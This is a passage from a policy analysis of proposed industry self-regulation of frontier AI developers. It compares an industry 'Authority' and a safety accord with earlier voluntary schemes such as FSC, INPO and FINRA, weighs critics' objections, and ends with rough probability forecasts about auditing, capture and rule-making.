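Having so few firms should help with shirking, since a founder that cheats bears a large part of the damage to the Authority's reputation. But it also weakens expulsion, the heaviest penalty a voluntary body has. FINRA can expel one broker out of thousands and continue operating. If the Authority expelled OpenAI, it would lose a third of its founders and perhaps a third of its money, and people would reasonably question whether it still existed. The other two founders would therefore have strong reason to settle for a private warning. INPO also has few members, but it has the support of an insurer and a federal regulator.

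The number of firms matters less than whether members are hurt by each other's breaches, as reactor owners are and Nasdaq's market makers were not. AI developers can be hurt in two ways. An incident at one lab can bring laws or public anger on all of them, and a lab that skips safety tests can release its model sooner and take customers from the others. Each founder therefore has good reason to want its rivals to follow the rules, but all three gain if the rules cost little to follow. This suggests that the Authority would be better at enforcing a modest standard than at adopting a demanding one.

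The accord includes auditors, as the older programmes with better results did, but ISO 14001 and FSC also had a published standard and a certificate that buyers valued. An auditor who assesses a company against its own controls and reports privately to its board works more like a consultant.

The older record is also too favourable a guide because the AI accord has no label. FSC got much of its strength from shops that wanted certified wood, and the Bangladesh Accord from brands that agreed to stop buying from unsafe factories. The AI accord gives developers' customers nothing comparable to act on. Investors and insurers may put more pressure on developers. According to Duball, Anthropic's prospectus for its share offering warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its products, and a company that has to describe such risks to shareholders could benefit from a respected audit.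 INPO's link with its insurer would be the model to copy.

The threat of regulation is weaker in Washington than in Europe. Trump opposes federal legislation, and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that earlier congressional proposals had been "rendered obsolete" by the technology, while the European Commission already has enforcement powers over the same developers. The Cato Institute also objects that the accord sets no limits on what the government may do to a company that falls short. It mentions export controls as a possible sanction and cites the government's dispute with Anthropic. An unpredictable threat is less effective than one that depends on conduct, because a company that expects punishment to follow political favour won't be much safer if it complies, and will put its effort into staying in favour.

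Frontier AI seems harder to oversee than forestry because of differences in visibility, speed and expertise. Satellites could record clearing in Mexico without any owner's permission, but most of what AI agents do happens inside company systems, where auditors would have to find it. FSC took more than a decade to settle how to treat large untouched forests, but the forests were still recognisably the same when it finished. David Robinson, who led safety work at OpenAI until he resigned, says in Emirates 24|7 that the time between model generations is "measured in weeks", so a rule that takes two years to write may address systems that nobody uses any more. Most of the people who can tell whether a safeguard is feasible work for the companies or depend on them for access, which makes the information problem worse than it was in forestry.

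The older record is therefore a fairly good guide to what happens when firms choose their own auditors and face no penalty. It is a weaker guide to boards, because neither the Authority nor the accord has FSC-style voting. NASD is the closest case to their boards, but one case can't support a confident forecast.

### Who should write the rules

Hassabis's proposal addresses a real problem. Testing the most powerful models takes scarce engineers and a great deal of computing, and some members of the Authority's working group think CAISI cannot cover it. The industry can fund its own testing body without waiting for Congress. Industry money need not compromise the tests if the body that collects it also chooses the testers. The Authority will both collect money from developers and accredit auditors, so it could copy Gujarat's central pool and random assignment almost exactly. Nothing in the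 reports suggests that the founders have considered this.

Supporters of private governance also argue that rules about process last longer than rules about technology, a point National Law Review makes about the accord. A law that tells developers how to build a model may be out of date within a year, while a duty to have effective controls and let someone test them may not. The Cato Institute adds that letting developers choose their own auditors avoids the usual problems of state licensing. Cato says little about who would stop a developer from choosing an easy auditor. The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence on that question, and it goes against Cato's position. The factory audits that Short and colleagues studied suggest that who pays the auditor has a smaller effect, but buyers usually decided which factories those auditors visited.

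Three critics think the plans will bind the companies too little, though their objections differ. Robinson calls the accord "no substitute for hard law" and says it gives the companies a lot of freedom. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, wants legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026).

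Smaller developers worry that the Authority will bind them too much. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He objected to who writes the rules, not to rules as such, and Cohere signed the Paris call alongside two of the labs he had criticised. The plan for the Authority gives him some grounds. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, would be outside the first round of evaluations, but the Authority would set the threshold that could bring them in later, under rules they may have had no vote on.

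Both complaints can be right, because a standard can be cheap for those who write it and expensive for everyone else. Suppose the required tests and audits cost any developer $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a company with $100 million would spend 20%. The large company could support the rule sincerely and still gain from it. Checking for the usual signs of capture, such as drafts that grow weaker, would miss this, because the drafts might even grow stricter.

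Still, the cartel theory doesn't fit all the facts. A cartel that wanted to burden its rivals would include Meta from the start, and the three founders asked for a federal supervisor before going ahead without one. They may have begun with the companies that were willing. Their decisions about membership will be better evidence of their motives than their statements so far.

The Cato Institute shares part of this worry. It notes that the accord's signatories may not be the leading developers in the future, that smaller firms had no part in drawing it up, and that a new lab that never signed would face no clear consequence for ignoring it.

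### Predictions

The following predictions are inferences from the comparison, and the percentages are rough judgements. They assume that the Authority launches in roughly its reported form and that Congress passes no law on frontier AI before the end of 2027.

There is about a 75 per cent chance that the Authority's first standards will mostly codify what its founders already do, because only companies are known to have a part in its design, the founders have most of the expertise, and a new body needs early agreement. This would be weak capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense if someone could also show intent, though codifying current practice might still help by holding a laggard to it. Strong capture, where the public would be better off without the Authority, is much less likely, at perhaps 15 per cent. It could happen if legislators treated the Authority as a reason not to act. A requirement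 in the first standard that forced a founder to delay a release or change a costly practice would be evidence against the 75 per cent estimate. Researchers should save the founders' published safety frameworks now, so that they can compare them with the standard when it appears. The voting rules will provide earlier evidence. If outsiders held a real majority on the board and had their own technical staff, the estimate would fall to about 50 per cent.

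Companies will meet the visible parts of the accord, but whether its controls work will stay unproven. It is very likely, at about 85 per cent, that at least five of the six signatories will say by the end of January 2027 that they have hired an outside auditor. That step is easy to take, tied to a date and easy to check, and firms have readily taken similar steps in the past. It is less likely, at about 65 per cent, that the controls themselves will work poorly, because companies now know how embarrassing a late disclosure can be, and OpenAI's search for past incidents shows that they can look hard when they want to. The most useful sign will be who first announces serious incidents in 2027. If developers announce most of them within days of discovery, compliance is better than this forecast. If outsiders keep announcing them first, as in the four OpenAI cases of 2026, the audits are not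 changing much. A second sign is whether any auditor publishes a finding that its client would have preferred to keep private.

California's assessors are slightly more likely than not (about 55 per cent) to do somewhat better than the accord's auditors, because a state can withdraw an assessor's designation. The outcome depends on whether officials choose the assessors and repeat some of their tests. The first sign of improvement would be a state agency refusing or withdrawing a designation because an assessor's work was poor.

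Deadlock is unlikely at the Authority at first, and more likely under the accord. If each company accepted a burdensome proposal with an independent probability of 0.8, all three founders would accept it about 51 per cent of the time, and all six signatories about 26 per cent. The founders' views are closer than that calculation assumes, since all three wanted a regulator. The accord's signatories include Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders spoke against having one. The Authority will probably adopt its first standard within a year of launching (about 70 per cent). The six signatories will probably fail to agree in 2027 on any shared rule that would hold back a model's release (about 80 per cent).

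The greater danger for the Authority is that it will be slow to produce a second edition of its standard. Its founders' interests will diverge once a rule affects them differently, for example if one sells more autonomous agents than the others. Outsiders could detect this slowness by measuring how long the Authority takes to adopt a rule after an incident its standard doesn't cover. The wiki incident exposed a similar gap, since the existing reporting rules did not clearly cover it. If the Authority takes more than a year to close the next gap, it will be about as slow as FSC in a field that changes far faster.
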